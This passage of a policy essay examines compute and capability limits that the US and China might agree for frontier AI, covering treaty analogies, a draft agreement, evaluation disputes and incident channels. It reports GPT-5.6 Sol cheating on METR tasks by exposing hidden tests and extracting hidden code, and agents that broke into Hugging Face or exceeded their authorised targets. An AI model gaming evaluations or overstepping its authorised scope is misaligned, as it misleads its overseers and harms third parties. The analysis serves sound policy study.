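A site that satellites could easily miss would exceed MIRI's limit within a month, while a secret run above 10²⁷ would require a cluster near the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal. This favours a high limit in the short term. But as algorithms improve, a cheater needs less compute to train a dangerous model and may not need to approach 10²⁷.

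Chip records would narrow the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If every new chip went into the register, governments would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

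### How long a limit should last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in frontier AI. In the model, cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation is possible until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These dates depend on the example's assumptions, so they are less reliable than the general finding that pauses become harder to sustain over time.

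A limit also needs a way to end if it succeeds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly covered states that wanted to leave early. Finke suggests judging any condition for relaxing a compute limit by four standards: whether it tracks the real risk, whether the parties can tell when it has been met, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

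No condition for ending the limit does well on all four criteria. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could use the wait to prepare to race. Progress in safety research tracks the risk better. But governments would have to agree on how much progress was enough, and some would not let a council of experts decide for them. A period without AI accidents is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone who wanted the limit to continue could deliberately cause an accident.

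Finke would postpone the question. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could end the agreement or extend it by two years. A party could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The recommendation gives governments a reason to start before they agree about safety, but the limit would need several revisions before the organisation had finished its work. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years.

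### An illustrative draft

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its agreement in one step. It suggests that the United States and China begin with joint statements and hotlines, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. An interim limit could fit between notification and a full treaty. The two governments might publish it as a political commitment, in identical words, so that neither legislature had to ratify it first. Seven clauses would cover the main points:

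1. Neither government will carry out or allow training that takes a model's total above 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. The total includes all training of the model and its earlier versions, and all output generated for that training, whether the developer keeps it or not. Developers declare an estimate before any run above 10²⁶.
3. One unintended excess of up to 5 per cent in each country each year is not a breach. An outside estimate of up to 1.5 times the limit is grounds for consultation, not proof of a breach.
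4. A joint commission answers questions within five days and receives the relevant training records within 30.
5. Observing the limit concedes nothing about which models are dangerous, about export controls or about the terms of a later treaty.
6. The governments review the number after 12 months. If they have not renewed or changed it after 18, the limit lapses.
7. Either government may leave on four months' notice and will observe the limit until the notice expires.

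Like the 150-kiloton cap, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a round number that would demand little of either government at first. It already appears in two published proposals and is probably close to the size of the largest current training runs. The analogy fails over time, because a developer that stays at 10²⁷ FLOP will still have better models every year. A freeze would also restrain American companies first, because they have more computing power, so Washington would probably ask for something in return.

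The draft's counting rule should be detailed, like the rules SALT II's negotiators wrote after SALT I left "heavy missile" undefined. Compliance would be harder to check than under SALT II, because satellites cannot see how many operations a chip has performed or which model they went into. The draft would also need a rule for numerical precision. MIRI's is a good candidate because it counts either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

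The allowance for a small excess comes from the understanding about slight breaches that accompanied the nuclear cap. Unlike a weapons designer, a developer can watch its compute total rise and stop the run, so it has less excuse for exceeding the limit by accident. The 5 per cent therefore mainly allows for mistakes in counting. The second half of the clause covers errors by the state doing the measuring, which the nuclear understanding did not. The factor of 1.5 is about the accuracy that American experts thought seismologists could reach without calibrating the Soviet test site. It is unknown whether analysts could estimate the compute used in a foreign training run that accurately.

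The direct model for a joint commission is the Standing Consultative Commission, which did not define a test "in an ABM mode" until six years after the ABM Treaty. A training run may last only a few months, so the five-day deadline comes from the MIRI draft, which shortened the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Standing Consultative Commission also dealt with weapons that governments owned. Under a compute limit, private companies would hold most of the records, and each government would need legal power to obtain them and share them with a rival.

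The fifth clause resembles the without-prejudice clause in the 1993 agreement between India and China. Washington could accept a limit without agreeing that larger models are dangerous, and Beijing could do so without accepting American controls on chips. Like the 1993 clause, it would protect legal positions but not the practical situation. A country that gained a lead while the limit was in force would keep that lead, and a later treaty could not remove the knowledge its engineers had gained.

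The review date draws partly on SALT I, whose limits the two governments kept after they expired in 1977. A compute limit that continued without a decision would become increasingly permissive, so the draft makes the limit lapse unless the governments act. The 18-month period is close to the date in Gan's example. The risk is that a government could end the limit by failing to reply, much as New START ended without a formal American answer to Putin's offer.

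The exit clause requires four months' notice, following Finke, who based that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. The ABM Treaty gave Russia six months' warning of the US withdrawal, and the United States then needed years to build its defences. By contrast, a company with a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP about a month after the notice expired. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and would make a departing country surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Those terms would give more protection, but a government that accepted them would have little need for an interim limit.

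### A disputed training run

Suppose the limit is in force and an American company plans a model that uses two trillion parameters for each token. The company will train the model on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a second stage, the model will attempt many problems, and the company will train it on 10 trillion tokens from the best attempts, which adds 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company declares a total of 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well below the limit.

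Chinese analysts observe the data centre by satellite and see it run for 190 days. They infer from its power supply that it holds the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. They calculate a total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Under the third clause, this estimate entitles Beijing to an explanation but does not prove a breach.

According to the company's records, the chips averaged only 32 per cent of their peak speed, which reduces the Chinese estimate to 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The records also show that the company's declaration was too low because it left out the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to generate 50 trillion tokens of attempts, most of which the company discarded. Adding this compute brings the company's own total to 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP as well. The two governments now agree that the run exceeded the limit by 4 per cent.

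The United States and China can still disagree about whether the excess was unintended. The company says it misread the counting rule. China answers that the rule plainly includes discarded output and that the company's lawyers must have known it. The records cannot show what anybody intended. The commission would most likely treat the run as the one excess the United States is allowed that year. China would then have a strong case against a second one.

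Beijing also has to decide whether to believe the records, which come from the company it suspects. Inspectors could rerun samples of the training and check that the results match the saved versions of the model. This would show that the recorded work took place, but it would not rule out further training by the company at another site. A chip register would help, but the draft does not include one.

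A month later, the company finds that its model can be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, and wants to spend another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training it to refuse. That would bring the total to 1.09 × 10²⁷, well beyond the 5 per cent allowance, and the draft has no exception for safety work. The MIRI draft would let its technical body authorise exceptions, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. Someone would still have to distinguish training that makes a model safer from training that makes it more useful, and the same run often does both.

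Meanwhile, a second American company uses newer methods to train an equally capable model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. China may consider that model just as dangerous as the first, but it has no grounds to complain to the commission because the run used less than half the permitted compute.

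## Capability limits and the dispute over how to test for them

A limit on what models can do would apply to both companies in that example, because their models are equally capable. It would also cover a small model that had learned dangerous skills from a large one, and it would not loosen every year as developers found more efficient ways to train. The United States and China could stop arguing about discarded output and numerical precision, but they would have to agree on a test. In 2026, evaluators reported widely different scores for the same model depending on how they ran or marked the test.

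### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is not how long the model can keep running.

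METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, *k* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half.

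GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

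| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A simplified example explains the large differences. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. With *k* set at 0.6, the formula gives horizons of 8, 51 and 161 hours. Reclassifying only four attempts has this effect because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

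If two governments had banned the release of any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. If the limit were 100 hours, the model would be illegal only if cheating counted as success. Both limits are longer than the longest tasks Transformer describes, so evaluators would have to extrapolate.

The wide intervals weaken the verdicts further. Soviet test yields were uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the top of the range was four times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under the usual rule and almost 900 times when METR discards the cheating. With the 71-hour estimate, neither an accuser nor the developer could prove whether the model exceeded 40 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

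The best way to score cheating depends on what the governments fear. If they want to know whether a model can replace a software engineer, an answer copied from a hidden file should count as a failure. If they fear that the model will break into computers, the copying is evidence of the skill they want to limit. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as a failure is sensible for the first purpose, but under a capability limit it would give a model a lower score for breaking the rules.

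### Two scores from two kinds of test software

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by exploring. A language model cannot play directly, so evaluators use a harness, which is software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses in September 2026.

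The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Evaluators can separately set the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
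| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would fall within a limit of 80 per cent at every setting in the Standard harness but exceed it at every setting in the Provider Adapter. A limit of 50 per cent would also require a rule about reasoning effort, because in the Standard harness Astra exceeds 50 per cent only at the three highest of the six settings. Fixing the test budget would not solve this, because the Standard run at medium effort cost about $48,000, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,000 and scored much higher.

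Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores. The Provider Adapter score matters more for a limit on dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best. But someone may build a better harness after a model has passed its test, and the model could then exceed the limit without further training. Negotiators would have to decide whether the limit applies to demonstrated or inherent capability, the question that divided the United States and Russia over missile defence.

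It is easy to mistakenly compare scores from different test harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Two governments could make the same mistake when comparing an American model with a Chinese one.

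Developers currently want high scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with that harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once OpenAI's software retained its reasoning. Under a capability limit, OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to defend the lower score and less reason to look for the settings that raised it.

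ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and ARC Prize does not claim that a near-perfect score means general intelligence. The test would also be a poor basis for a lasting limit, because one model has already reached the top of the scale and a more capable successor could hardly score higher.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

No government has set a capability limit of this kind, but the largest developers have their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

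OpenAI has applied these levels without waiting for proof. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level. The threshold determined what safeguards the company used but did not prevent release, which began two days later with restrictions on the model's use for hacking.

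Treating doubt as a reason for safeguards is sensible when the company making the judgement also bears the burden of the safeguards, but it would be riskier under an agreement between rivals. If OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a breach, the Chinese government might cite the report as an admission, and American companies would start to express less doubt. An agreement would need something like a without-prejudice clause for precautionary reports, so that a developer could raise a concern without conceding that its model had exceeded the limit.

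Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones that could do far more damage. In June 2026 the company judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. Experts have to judge where known weapons end and novel ones begin, and governments are unlikely to publish the experiments that would settle the question.

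Each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and often writes the test as well. OpenAI wrote one after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The new test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The comparison may be sound, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result because it was selling Astra.

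Outside evaluators provide a partial check. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, the point at which a model could greatly speed up AI research. METR based that conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, because its own measurement had failed. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

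The US government has a small role. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), President Trump signed an order in June under which the government asks for a month's access to advanced models before their release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

A developer can also change its own limits, whereas a party to a treaty usually cannot do so without the other party's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Companies need some freedom to correct badly chosen thresholds, but both of these provisions loosen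 the limits when competition is strongest.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It commits each company to four layers of control:

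- internal controls that monitor what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four layers sets a capability level at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with a lax threshold could therefore pass its audit by following its own rules.

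Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. If one company's auditor counts cheating as failure and another's counts it as success, their reports will not be comparable. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. An Axios reporter summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

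### Two names for the subject of one dialogue

The accord's title reflects a change in official vocabulary. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new term had already caused a minor disagreement with China.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to begin a government dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year break in direct talks on AI safety. Shortly before their September summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted "an incident line" for constant communication. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework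 ahead of Washington summit* reports that the next step was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

The leaders approved both the dialogue and the channel at the summit. China's foreign ministry called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House used the term "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on it.

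The two names cause no problems as long as both governments use them for the same technology. But if the American definition covers only the most advanced systems, China would count an accident involving an ordinary software agent as an AI incident, while the United States might not count it as an SI incident. Researchers use "superintelligence" even more narrowly, for AI far more capable than people, so a treaty that limited superintelligence without defining it could mean almost anything.

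### What counts as an incident

The definition of "incident" matters more, because it determines when either government has to call the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. He also asked who would staff each end of the line.

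Experts interviewed by VOA proposed different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

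If an American company's agent left its test environment and copied files from a Chinese university without damaging anything, Triolo's trigger would require Washington to tell Beijing, but Chan's would not. Under Sisson's division the case would be an accident, but Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion first would have no obvious way to know that. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

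Washington also has to learn of the intrusion before it can report it. Triolo said both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then a shared threshold for telling each other. California's usual 15-day deadline would be far too long. A low threshold would produce many trivial reports and reveal a good deal about each country's laboratories, but a high one might leave Beijing to find the American agent without a warning from Washington.

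The two governments could build on existing work to agree on a vocabulary. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

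### What the November meetings added

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, officials could usefully compare how each side treats cheating, harnesses and reasoning effort before anyone proposes a limit, even if neither side reveals its scores.

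At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi that day did not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two leaders would adopt "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, also quotes him as favouring "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Apart from the understanding on human control of military decisions, the American remarks barely described the guardrails.

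Neither government wants to slow down. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and called American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In September Beijing had rejected appeals for a slowdown from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an editorial in the state-run China Daily called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

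Chinese officials take the risks seriously. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security listed six of them in an essay that month. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slower development and that some readers may take it as only the journal's view.

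China relies on technical standards, security assessments and outside testing. Its developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. American officials can test these models without asking the Chinese government, but Chinese officials would need access from an American company to test most leading American models in the same depth. However, if later testing showed that an open-weight model exceeded an agreed limit, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

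### Graded levels or one line

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has argued for graded response levels instead of a single red line. Graded levels suit uncertain measurements because a small difference in a score need not decide between doing nothing and halting a company's main product. They also require little of reluctant governments at the start.

Suppose a developer had to notify both governments of a model with a horizon above 10 hours, admit outside evaluators above 50 hours and suspend release above 250 hours. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would put it at three different levels, so the argument about cheating would continue. The governments could make that argument matter less by letting the highest estimate trigger notification and testing, but suspending release only if every agreed scoring method put the horizon above 250 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then undergo more tests and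 stay on sale. Overestimating a model's horizon would take up some of its developer's time, but underestimating it could leave a dangerous model in use.

The incident channel could have levels too. Technical staff might handle an agent that strayed into a university server, but any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, as Sisson recommends.

Schelling's wading child illustrates a weakness of capability levels. At each boundary, a government can ask for one more test before it accepts the next restriction, and a company can release a slightly stronger model while officials argue. A single clear prohibition gives them less to bargain over. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first and discusses an open letter on superintelligence. The letter calls for a ban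 on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public supports it.

The rule "Do not build superintelligence" is easy to remember, but inspectors have no test for when a laboratory has begun to break it. The MIRI draft therefore had to use a compute limit instead. A government that calls all advanced AI "super intelligence" would also struggle to explain which projects it had promised to stop.

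A single limit makes more sense for conduct than for capability. Two governments could each agree to keep their AI agents out of the computers that control the other's nuclear weapons, whatever the agents' time horizons or benchmark scores. Investigators of a breach might struggle to establish who sent the agent, but they would not need to agree on how capable it was.
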